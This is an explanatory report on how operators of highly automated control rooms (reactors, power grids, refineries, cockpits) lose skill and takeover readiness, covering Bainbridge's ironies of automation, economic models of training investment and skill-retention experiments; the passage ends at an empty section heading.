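# Skill decay and takeover readiness among operators of highly automated control rooms

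## What control room operators do and what automation changes

A control room operator runs an industrial system, such as a power grid, nuclear reactor or oil refinery, from a room of displays and controls that may be far from the equipment. The term operator also covers airline pilots, who do closely related work in a cockpit. Over the past half-century, automatic systems have taken over most of the minute-by-minute adjustments in both settings. The operator sets goals for the automation and monitors it, which engineers call supervisory control. A takeover occurs when the automation fails or reaches its limits and the operator has to resume diagnosis, decision-making or control. Takeover readiness is the ability to do this correctly in the time available. Operators may go months or years without a real takeover, so their readiness is uncertain.

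### A pump trips

In a pressurised water reactor, large pumps feed water to the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it into steam for the turbine. If one of a plant's two pumps trips (stops) at full power, steam keeps leaving at the full rate, too little water arrives to replace it, and the water level in the steam generators falls. If it falls far enough, the protection system shuts the reactor down. To keep the reactor running, an operator or an automatic system has to cut the turbine's steam demand and the reactor's power to what the remaining pump can support.

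*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Department of Energy, described how people handle such faults by hand. When an alarm sounds, the operators work out what it means, perhaps sending a colleague into the plant to look. They then find the right procedure, confirm that its prerequisites hold and carry out the steps, any of which they may skip or do out of order. Feedwater is also awkward to control manually, because the right flow depends on reactor power, coolant temperature, the rate of steaming and the temperature of the feedwater, and because operators seldom get to practise on a real plant.

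In a more automated room, software detects the lost pump and starts a runback, a rapid reduction of power to a preset level. The operators check that the runback is happening and that it is enough, which it may not be. At Comanche Peak Unit 2 in Texas, a feedwater pump tripped at full power in March 2024 after its control valve lost both its main and its backup electricity supply. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 17, 2024* (2024), an automatic runback to 60 percent power was in progress, but the operators expected low water levels to trigger an automatic shutdown and shut the reactor down by hand first. Feedwater pump trips are not unusual. *Millstone 2 trips offline, unscheduled outage underway* (2026), a thread on an industry forum, reproduces the official notice of another, on 3 August 2026, which also ended in a manual shutdown.

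Quinn and colleagues wanted more automation of this sort, partly because each shutdown stops production for about two days. They reviewed 383 US reactor shutdowns between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. In 41 of those, operators had taken manual control of a normally automatic system. The sample leaves out every takeover that kept the reactor running, and an unsuccessful takeover was one of the grounds for inclusion, so these figures can't show how often takeovers fail.

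### The work in four places

Grid operators keep generation and consumption in balance, which holds the frequency steady. They also keep the flow on each line and the voltage in each area within limits, and plan what to do if a line or power station fails. RTE, the French transmission company, describes these duties in its annual safety review, *Bilan sûreté 2024* (2025), and adds that balance and line flows, once fairly separate problems, now need attention at the same time.

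Automation on the French grid is layered by time scale. In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, Parisot (2025) describes protection devices in substations that act within milliseconds, controllers covering around ten substations that act within seconds, and a control centre that works from minutes to days ahead and sets targets for the layer below. In its ten-year network plan, RTE (2025) describes installing controllers that cut wind and solar output across a zone when the network would otherwise overload. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) describes a controller of this kind that accounts for how long each overload may last and uses fast batteries to cover for the slower cuts in generation.

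Operators in the control centre now work with more screens. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes control rooms that responded to each new complication by adding another application and more alarms, until the mental load became hard to manage. AI tools that propose remedies for overloaded lines have started to arrive, though *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) judged that their use in grid control rooms was still at an early stage. New software also brings new faults. RTE counted 23 significant events involving its control equipment in 2024, compared with about ten a year since 2021, and mainly blamed changes to its network-study tools.

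A nuclear control room has a small crew of licensed operators who monitor the plant, work through written procedures and direct colleagues working at the equipment. Automatic controllers regulate feedwater, pressure and, in many plants, the control rods. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all NRC staff, expect new designs to automate much more and to change the operator's role.

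At a refinery, a console operator looks after one or more process units, such as a distillation column, through screens showing temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Field operators walk the plant, listen to the machinery and turn the valves that can't be controlled from the console. Simple controllers hold each measurement at its target. On top of these, many refineries run advanced process control (APC), software that continuously adjusts many settings at once. Console operators used to make these adjustments by hand, and people still do much of the work of starting up a unit or handling a process upset.

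In an airliner one pilot flies while the other monitors, talks to air traffic control and reads checklists. The autopilot and autothrottle hold course, height and speed, and a flight management computer supplies the route. Pilots usually fly the take-off and most landings by hand, so they get a few minutes of practice on an ordinary working day. Reactor operators don't get this kind of routine practice at handling the loss of a feedwater pump, which they can practise deliberately only in a simulator.

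### Where automation can act

Two control rooms that look alike can be automated in very different ways. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages at which a machine can do part of the work. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, used a similar division for nuclear plants and gave an example of each stage. The pump trip illustrates these stages.

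| Stage | Nuclear control room example | What it could do when the pump trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Alarm system | Sounds an alarm when the pump stops |
| Analysing it | Operator-support system that looks for the cause of an abnormality | Identifies a lost power supply and rules out a faulty sensor |
| Choosing an action | Computer-based procedure that reads plant data and recommends a step | Recommends cutting power to 60 percent |
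| Carrying it out | Software that issues a sequence of control commands | Lowers turbine load and inserts the control rods |

At any stage, automation can also be more or less independent of the operator. O'Hara and colleagues set out five levels, from fully manual to autonomous. The middle level is operation by consent, in which a computer-based procedure might run a batch of steps, then wait for the operator to approve the next. Researchers combine stage and level into the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it.

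The stage that is automated determines which skills the operator stops practising. An operator whose software only carries out commands still diagnoses and decides every day, but loses practice at diagnosis if the software does that too. Researchers dispute whether the degree of automation also predicts how well people perform in a real control room. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing performance data suit complex workplaces, and say the model has "questionable predictive value".

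### One bad takeover, four possible causes

Four terms recur in research on takeovers, and people often use them loosely. Skill decay, or skill fade, is losing a learned ability, or quick access to it, through lack of use. The out-of-the-loop problem is a poor takeover by someone who, however skilled, has not been following the process. That person lacks situation awareness, which is knowledge of what the process is doing now, what that means and what it will do next. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Complacency is checking automation less after it has worked well for a long time.

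In *JPM Sim-e*, an examination exercise for reactor operators, a feedwater pump trips and the automatic runback fails to start. The candidate has to notice the failure, lower the turbine load by hand to 66 percent at 15 percent a minute, and insert the control rods manually because they have failed to move automatically. From full power, the load reduction takes a little over two minutes.

In a hypothetical example, the same fault occurs on a real shift. The operator starts responding ninety seconds late, and the reactor trips on low water level. The plant's recorders would show the same delay in each of the following cases.

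The operator may have seen at once that the runback had failed, but hesitated over the controls because she had last cut load by hand eleven months earlier, in a simulator. If so, the delay was due to skill decay, and the remedy is practice.

Alternatively, the operator may have been able to work the controls quickly enough, but had not looked at the feedwater system for an hour and did not know that the second pump was already running badly. She would then have spent the ninety seconds finding out what state the plant was in. More rehearsal of load reductions would not have prevented this, but clearer displays, a fuller handover between shifts or a more active part in running the plant would have helped.

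A third possibility is that she knew the plant's condition but misunderstood the software. She thought the runback started after a short delay, so she waited for it, but a setting left over from maintenance had switched it off. In that case, she needed a display showing what the automation was set to do and training in its logic, though simpler logic would have been better still.

Complacency would look the same on the recorders but different to the operator. In this case, the runback has worked every time in her career, so she does not check the light that would show it had not started. An alarm for a failed runback would address this lapse. Drills in which the automation sometimes fails might address the habit of not checking.

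These causes overlap. Complacency is a common way of falling out of the loop, but an operator who has just started a shift can be out of the loop without being complacent. A simulator can help to separate the causes. If an operator responds slowly even when the instructor has told her exactly what is about to fail, the problem is probably skill. If she responds quickly under those conditions, more practice at the same manoeuvre is unlikely to fix what went wrong on shift.

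### Why so much of the evidence comes from cockpits

Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft and train their crews in full-scope simulators, which are replica cockpits driven by a model of the whole aircraft. Flight recorders preserve what happened, and public agencies publish the investigations. But a refinery is nearly unique, and its owner may publish nothing. Control room designers have therefore borrowed from aviation. When O'Hara and colleagues searched human factors standards for advice on displays for automation, they found little outside the US Federal Aviation Administration's design guide. They adapted their five levels from a scheme by the aviation researcher Charles Billings.

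How well findings about pilots apply to control room operators depends first on how quickly each must act. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have to fly the aircraft within seconds. In control rooms, machines handle most events that fast. A representative of RTE told members of the French Assemblée nationale that the company has four seconds to avoid a blackout, too little for a person to read a screen and choose a remedy. The problems left to people are usually slower. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frazzled at FitzPatrick* describes ice building up at a reactor's water intake. The operators first cut power to 75 percent and turn off one of three circulating pumps, and shut the reactor down only when the water has dropped to four feet below normal. Dickerson and colleagues point out that the nuclear reaction in a large water-cooled reactor slows as the reactor heats up, which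 also gives operators a chance to find the cause. A control room takeover therefore tends to be a problem of diagnosis and choice, and findings about pilots' hand-flying probably apply to it less well than findings about how pilots monitor and think.

The other difference is whether the operator can stop the process safely. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) contrasted plants that people can shut down with an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise. A reactor's control rods drop fully in within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off decay heat, and someone has to make sure it is removed. At Comanche Peak, the plant did this by sending steam to the condenser. After another pump trip, described in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 28, 2022* (2022), relief valves on the steam generators removed the heat. Refineries can shut down too, but this costs money,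 and both shutdown and restart carry some hazard. A grid is more like the aircraft, because a shutdown is the accident its operators are trying to prevent. A reactor operator who feels rusty can often shut down safely and lose two days' output, but a grid operator has no equivalent choice.

A test of whether operators can still take over therefore has to specify the event, the time available, and how long the crew has gone without practice. If a crew can trip a reactor smoothly a month after simulator training, that doesn't show whether the same crew could, a year later, carry out a runback in two minutes when the software has always done it for them.

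## Why better automation could leave operators less able to take over

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. Four years earlier, investigators had blamed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident partly on the plant's operators. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to take people out of such systems altogether.

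Bainbridge thought that automating tasks out of distrust for operators would backfire. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, perhaps with little thought about how to support them. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

### What an operator loses by watching

When raising a flow by hand from one steady level to another, an experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments and the flow settles quickly, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and makes the flow oscillate around the target. The experienced operator knows how large each adjustment should be and when to make it. Bainbridge thought these refinements of skill were especially likely to fade without practice, so an operator who has watched automation for years might control the plant like a novice.

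An operator who was out of practice would have to wait for the plant to respond to each adjustment before making the next. If a reading went the wrong way, she could not easily tell whether the plant had a fault or she had misjudged the adjustment, and every correction would add to her workload. She would also be taking over when something was already wrong, so the job would need more skill than usual.

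This step in the argument has a gap, because the studies Bainbridge cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and included no group of experts who had stopped practising. A former expert may regain the skill within minutes, but a novice can't learn it that quickly. Experiments on skill retention, covered in the next section, are a better guide to how much skill fades and how fast.

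Operators also need to know how the plant behaves so that they can work out a response to a fault that no procedure covers. People retrieve knowledge quickly if they use it often. As an example of unused knowledge, Bainbridge asked readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and never thought about since. She also held that people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves them with facts they can't connect to the task.

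If that is right, the first generation of automated plants had a hidden advantage because their operators had once run the process by hand. Those operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator who was 25 in 1983 would be 68 now, so those later generations already run the plants that automated early. They never had the manual skills, so their problem isn't strictly skill decay. Comparing operators trained before and after automation might reveal this problem, which a study that retested the same operators every year could miss completely.

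A well-practised operator still needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge described this knowledge as predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out from the readings, such as that a tank will be full in twenty minutes or that a pump can't take any more load. This takes time, so operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from automation doesn't get that time and must act on very little information, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

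Bainbridge thought operators could not stay in the loop by watching closely. Citing early laboratory research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, confirms that detection declines but suggests that the decline is more gradual than sudden. In results from three laboratories, people detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at first and between about half and three-quarters after 80 to 120 minutes. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference. Researchers still disagree about whether tired watchers see less, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking.

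These experiments differ greatly from control-room work, and the review notes "a degree of unreality" in much of the field. Signals in the three laboratories came about thirty times an hour, whereas an operator may wait months for the failure she is supposed to catch. In at least one experiment, people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were rarer, so operators may miss more than the laboratory figures suggest. However, operators also talk to colleagues, answer phones and deal with minor alarms, which breaks up the watch. Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" is probably too strong for a real shift, but nobody should count on an operator to notice a rare fault unprompted.

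She proposed leaving this monitoring to alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log is the traditional way to hold their attention, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge argued that asking a person to check a computer that makes better decisions than she does is an "impossible task". A computer can weigh more variables, more quickly, than any operator, so the operator cannot rework its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, her judgement is a poor test of it. This problem applies strongly to advanced process control, where an operator may not be able to reconstruct the reasons for an adjustment. It applies much less to a reactor runback, where the operator mostly needs to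 see whether power is falling fast enough.

Automation can also conceal a fault while it develops. Suppose a tank springs a small leak. The level controller opens the inlet valve slightly to compensate, and opens it further as the leak grows, so the level on the operator's screen stays flat. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can do nothing more and the level starts to drop. The operator takes over at that point, with a large leak and no spare flow. If she had been controlling the tank by hand, she would probably have noticed that she kept having to open the valve. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage". The operator may have all the skill she needs and still respond late, because the level on her screen showed no sign of the leak.

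Some operators seem to have tried to protect their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### How much time the failure allows

The time an operator has to respond largely determines whether any of these losses matters in a particular failure. Bainbridge wanted the plant to shut itself down if doing so was simple and cheap, and she divided all other failures by speed.

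Some failures develop within a few seconds and give no warning. Even an operator with perfect skill and complete knowledge of the plant's state would respond too late, so the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. RTE has four seconds to prevent a French blackout, so retraining operators would not help in that case.

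Other failures allow time to act but not to think. An operator can "buy time" with a response she has practised until it is automatic. This requires frequent practice on an accurate simulator and works only for types of failure that somebody has foreseen. If the response needs more actions than one person can complete in time, automation has to do some of them. Loss of manual skill does the most damage in failures of this kind, such as the failed runback described earlier, with its two-minute load reduction.

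When a process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. Fast manual control matters less than knowing how the plant works and finding out what state it is in. Bainbridge was fairly optimistic about such cases, since people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed.

Nuclear regulators now set a similar, cautious limit on how soon a plant may rely on its operators. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about thirty minutes. According to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant's safety should not depend on any operator action during roughly the first half hour. ONR counts from when the control room receives the signal that a safety system is needed, while the association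 of western European regulators counts from the fault itself. In its guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests thirty minutes for actions in the control room and sixty for actions out in the plant.

ONR describes the thirty-minute rule as a design principle, and the figure does not come from timing operators. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when alarms are multiplying and they do not yet understand the situation. It therefore mainly protects against operators being out of the loop. It gives them about as long as Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for the process before a shift.

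Fast takeovers still happen under such a rule because it covers safety, not production. ONR allows operators to act sooner for commercial reasons, as long as they can't defeat a correctly working safety system. After a feedwater pump trip, a crew could have two minutes to act to maintain the plant's output, but half an hour before the plant's safety depended on them. Older plants may also depart from the rule if their owners can justify it. The rule does not cover accidents more severe than the plant's designers planned for. In those cases, ONR tells inspectors to treat with considerable caution any claim that operators will act early.

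### Why an organisation might choose to keep less skill

Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice on the job. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) asked whether a company would want to pay for that training, which Bainbridge had not considered, and found that a well-run organisation might rationally choose not to.

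The model describes people who look for errors with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes stops working. In a control room, the checker would be software that diagnoses faults. In each period the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, and without them its staff lose a fixed fraction of their skill. The organisation knows this and bears the full cost of every error its staff miss, so it has no reason to be careless.

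Three sources of evidence help a person spot an error: what someone without specialist training could see, what specialist skill adds, and what the checker adds. In the model these simply add up. With the numbers Gan and Gan chose, the probability of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where K is the person's skill, G is the checker's contribution and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The 0.25 is the untrained person's evidence, and the 1.645 holds false alarms at 5 percent.

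In the illustration, the best checker (G = 16) works with staff whose skill has shrunk to 0.48. Together, the checker and staff have 16.73 units of evidence and detect 99.3 percent of errors. When the checker fails, 0.73 units remain and detection drops to 21.5 percent.

The same formula shows why the organisation let skill fall so far. One more unit of skill would raise the share of errors detected from 53 to 64 percent when these people work alongside the weakest checker in the illustration. Alongside the best checker, the share would rise only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent, which is hardly worth paying for. With no checker, it would rise from 21 to 37 percent, but a working checker has only a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period. A better checker therefore lowers the everyday return on skill, so the organisation pays for less of it.

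Gan and Gan worked out what this implies for three checkers, assuming each had worked continuously for a long time before it failed.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. The last column looks reassuring because the organisation starts retraining as soon as the checker fails. Retraining would help a control room whose diagnostic software was out of service for months, but in a takeover that lasts minutes, the crew has only the skill it brought to the shift.

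The best checker gives the best results overall. Averaged over a long run, the organisation using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, against 15.0 percent with the weakest checker, even though it misses more during failures (41.3 percent against 23.0 percent, third row). This comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. A storm that disabled a grid's software and also knocked out power lines would break that assumption, and the organisation's operators would then have less skill than it needs.

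Gan and Gan also calculated the cost of requiring staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the best checker, this rule raises the organisation's total cost by about 15 percent, but the total is still less than half the cost with the weakest checker and no rule. On these numbers, it makes more sense to install the better checker and require a reserve of skill than to use a weaker one. A requirement matters more when an organisation can push some of the harm onto others. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that its staff detect 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

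The result depends on skill and software being substitutes. If software instead turned up patterns that only an expert could interpret, expertise would become more valuable, and a company might train more. In Gan and Gan's model, skill and software are always substitutes if staff are allowed a false-alarm rate above about 2.3 percent. Under a stricter limit, better checking software still reduces training if untrained staff using the existing software can already detect half the errors.

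The model also leaves out situation awareness and assumes that staff know the checker has failed, so the whole drop from 75.0 to 21.5 percent comes from lost skill. An operator who also lacked situation awareness, or who believed the software was still running, could do worse than the table shows.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, use a different model and reach a different conclusion about which improvements are dangerous. They separate the quality of an automatic system's work from how often the system fails. In their simplest case, with a single employer, a worker's future skill has value only when the system is down. Improving the quality of the system's work therefore has no effect on how much practice the firm provides, but making the system fail less often reduces practice because the firm expects to need the worker less.

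As automation becomes more reliable, employers want to pay for less practice, but a worker needs more of it to keep her skill because rarer failures give her fewer chances to do the job alone. With the rates of learning and forgetting that Singh and colleagues use for illustration, a worker whose system fails 45 percent of the time keeps her skill if 57 percent of the work passes through her. If the system fails 5 percent of the time, 92 percent of the work must pass through her.

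Which model fits depends on what the operator normally does. If she compares her own diagnosis with the software's, her skill adds something even when the software works, as Gan and Gan assume. If she stands by while an automatic controller regulates feedwater, she is closer to the worker in the single-employer case.

Competition for staff can change the result again. When workers can move between firms that pay the same, they prefer jobs that build their skills. Singh and colleagues find that better automation can then lead firms to offer more practice, while more reliable automation can increase or reduce it. This pressure is probably weaker where much of an operator's knowledge applies to only one plant, as at many refineries.

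### Why retraining can come too late

Gan and Gan use a short calculation to show what is wrong with accepting a low level of skill and planning to retrain staff if the automation ever fails for a long time.

Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to do the job acceptably without automation, and they lose 10 percent of their skill each period. The automation fails today, and training starts at once but has no effect until four periods from now. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To stay at 1 or better until the training takes effect, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

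The wait is four periods, but the exponent is three because staff make today's decision before any loss has happened. They have to cover the decisions at periods zero to three, and only three losses occur between the first and the last. By period four, the new training has arrived. In general, the starting level is the required level divided by the surviving fraction raised to the power of the delay minus one.

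The faster skill declines, the larger the reserve must be. At 15 percent a period, the rate used in the table above, the starting level would have to be about 1.63. It could be lower if some training was already under way, if the automation came back sooner, or if doing the job by hand kept people in practice.

The calculation suits a long outage, such as a refinery running for weeks without its advanced process control. It does not apply to a two-minute takeover, which leaves no time for training, so the crew must already have the required skill.

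### When less skill is still a good bargain

Operators' loss of skill does not by itself mean that automation makes the plant less safe. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing people and machines by expected value, which means multiplying the probability of each kind of mistake by the severity of its consequences and adding up the results. An invented example shows how much skill operators could lose with the plant still safer overall than it would be without automation.

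Imagine a plant with 100 faults a year. Ninety-eight are ordinary, and mishandling one costs 1 unit. Two are severe, and mishandling one costs 10. Operators working by hand mishandle 1 percent of the ordinary faults and 5 percent of the severe ones, so the expected cost for the year is

(98 × 0.01 × 1) + (2 × 0.05 × 10) = 0.98 + 1.00 = 1.98

The plant then automates its response to ordinary faults, which cuts their failure rate to 0.1 percent and their expected cost from 0.98 to 0.098 a year. Operators still handle the severe faults, now with less practice. The plant is worse off only if severe faults cost more than 1.882 a year, which would bring the total above 1.98. That happens when operators mishandle more than about 9.4 percent of them, nearly double the earlier rate.

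That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. If a mishandled severe fault does 1,000 units of damage instead of 10, the break-even failure rate falls from 9.4 percent to about 5.04 percent, and almost any loss of skill would outweigh what the automation saves on ordinary faults. The higher figure is more reasonable if such a fault could cause a widespread blackout or a refinery explosion.

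The frequency of severe faults matters too. If automation doubled it from two a year to four, with the cost back at 10, operators would have to mishandle no more than 4.7 percent of them, a lower rate than they managed before. Severe faults could become more frequent if automation hid small faults until they became large ones, as in the leaking tank, or if a company used its new software to run equipment closer to its limits.

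The sum leaves out the cost of the automation and of any extra training. It also treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to frequent minor losses with the same average, which a regulator may reasonably reject. ONR's half-hour rule governs how the plant is designed to respond to a fault, and good performance in normal operation doesn't exempt a company from it. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value.

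### What only measurement can settle

In both models, a company's routine performance can improve while its operators become less able to take over, even if nobody is negligent. A good routine record is therefore weak evidence of readiness. Neither model can show whether this effect exists in a particular control room or how large it is there. That depends on how quickly operators lose the relevant skills, whether simulator practice replaces what they used to learn on shift, and how often they fail when a severe fault arises.

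An owner could track a plant's severe faults for most of an operator's career and still not know whether operators there mishandle them more often than the break-even rate. In the invented example, operators who mishandle 5 percent of severe faults make one such mistake every ten years on average, while those at the break-even rate of 9.4 percent make one about every five years.

Deliberate testing is quicker, but an occasional drill isn't enough. Gan and Gan calculated that, in their model, a test with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't would measure skill with a standard error of about 0.8 units. A person at the middle checker's skill level who stopped practising would lose 0.37 units in one period, so the test could easily miss the loss. If each case were a twenty-minute simulator scenario, all 200 would take about 67 hours, so researchers have to pool results across many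 people, wait longer between tests or use much simpler tasks.

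## Experiments on how fast process control skills fade

Psychologists have run retention experiments for more than a century, teaching people a task, keeping them away from it for days or months, and then testing them again. These experiments are useful because no single plant can test its operators often enough to learn how fast they lose skill. Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of them in 1998. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes its results in detail and reworks them.

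Both analyses measure loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread. Losing one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of a newly trained group to about its 16th percentile. Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss in people tested within a day. After more than a year without use, the average loss was 1.27 or 1.40 standard deviations (Tatel gives both figures). Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, with a correlation of about 0.5.

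| Time without use | Loss in Arthur and colleagues' analysis (number of results) | Loss in Tatel's reworking, accuracy of physical skills only (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
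| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The losses in the middle column don't rise steadily, partly because each row combines experiments on different tasks. Some of those tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, had little to do with any job. For the right-hand column, Tatel used studies published by 1998 but kept only skills that involve physical action. Compared with the middle column, the loss in the first week almost disappears and the loss after a year doubles, although that last figure comes from only seven results.

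*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed for each month they don't use a skill. At that rate, they lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about thirteen.

These averages are a weak guide to any particular task. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in how much accuracy people lost. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in the studies were longer than a year.

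### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and much larger losses in accuracy (1.02) than in speed (0.33). The greater loss on mental tasks is a concern for control rooms, where a takeover usually involves more thinking than physical dexterity. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also linked heavier mental demands to greater decay.

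Researchers disagree about whether people lose more skill on tasks with a fixed sequence and a clear end, such as starting up a plant, than on continuous tasks such as steering. Wang found that they do. Arthur and colleagues had found the reverse, but suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their sample were also mental ones. Tatel found no difference in accuracy between the two types.

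The evidence on complexity also conflicts. In Tatel's data, people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) suggests instead that skills for monitoring a process and predicting its behaviour may fade faster than the skill of following a short procedure. The two findings may be compatible, since Tatel included only tasks with a physical component, many of them medical. A surgical technique can have many steps but require little diagnosis of hidden faults.

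### Lost skill or lost access

Someone who fails a retention test may have lost the skill, or may still have it in memory but struggle to retrieve it. Tatel describes two older explanations: trace decay, in which the memory weakens through lack of use, and interference, in which later learning makes the memory harder to retrieve. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork developed the interference explanation into what they called a new theory of disuse. In this theory, a learned skill stays in long-term memory and only becomes harder to retrieve, especially as people learn and use competing skills.

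If time alone weakens memory, two operators who last started up a unit a year ago should be about equally rusty. But if learning a similar procedure interferes with memory of the first, an operator who spent that year learning to start up another unit could be rustier than a colleague who was on leave.

Early researchers tested themselves. In 1906 Edgar Swift published the results of learning to type for 50 days, stopping for just over two years and then practising again for 11 days. Another experimenter returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Both had lost skill but regained it faster than they had first acquired it. Some of the skill must therefore have survived, but this doesn't prove that the Bjorks are right, because a partly faded memory would also speed up relearning.

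In an emergency, the effect on the plant is the same whether an operator has lost a skill or just can't recall it. The difference matters more when there is time to try again, because a skill the operator just can't recall could come back after a few attempts.

### Starting up a simulated waste-water plant

The most relevant experiments for control rooms come from Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Participants start up a simulated wastewater treatment plant. They open a valve to a set flow, wait until a tank holds 200 litres, open the next valve, wait for 400 litres, and continue through heating and separation, for a total of 13 steps. While doing this, they also have to read and enter the level of another tank every 50 seconds.

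Start-up is a sensible task to study because operators do it rarely and it can be dangerous. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the US Chemical Safety Board warned plants to take special care when restarting, because many activities happen at once and people run many normally automatic systems by hand.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three studies with 80 engineering students in each. In the first, students carried out the 13 steps in order within three minutes. The second added a branch, where a heater's temperature determined which further steps were correct. In the third, students had to watch a tank's level during the start-up and make separate adjustments when it crossed a limit. Students had four minutes in each of the two harder versions.

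Training took two hours. Students explored the simulation, started the plant four times with a manual and then four times without it. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The test group had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
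- The mental rehearsal group did exercises about the procedure, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a faulty sequence, without running the plant.

The remaining students had no refresher. Everyone returned two weeks after the original training and started the plant without help. Frank and Kluge report mistakes as a share of the maximum possible, which converts to roughly the following numbers of mistakes per person.

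| Task (maximum mistakes) | No refresher, end of training | No refresher, two weeks later | Mental rehearsal, two weeks later | Test, two weeks later | Practice, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence (15) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Branching sequence (19) | 5 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Two sequences at once (21) | 6 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Students without a refresher made more than twice as many mistakes after two weeks. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the training figures come from each student's best attempt and the later ones from a single first attempt. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups, which shows a clear benefit from practice.

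Even a few mistakes could greatly reduce production, because one wrong step can stop the plant from producing anything. On the branching task, students without a refresher averaged 396 litres of purified gas at the end of training and 19 litres two weeks later. The mental rehearsal group averaged less than one litre, the practice group 106 and the test group 160. Practice was better for avoiding mistakes on this task, but the test group did at least as well on output.

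### Why testing did not win

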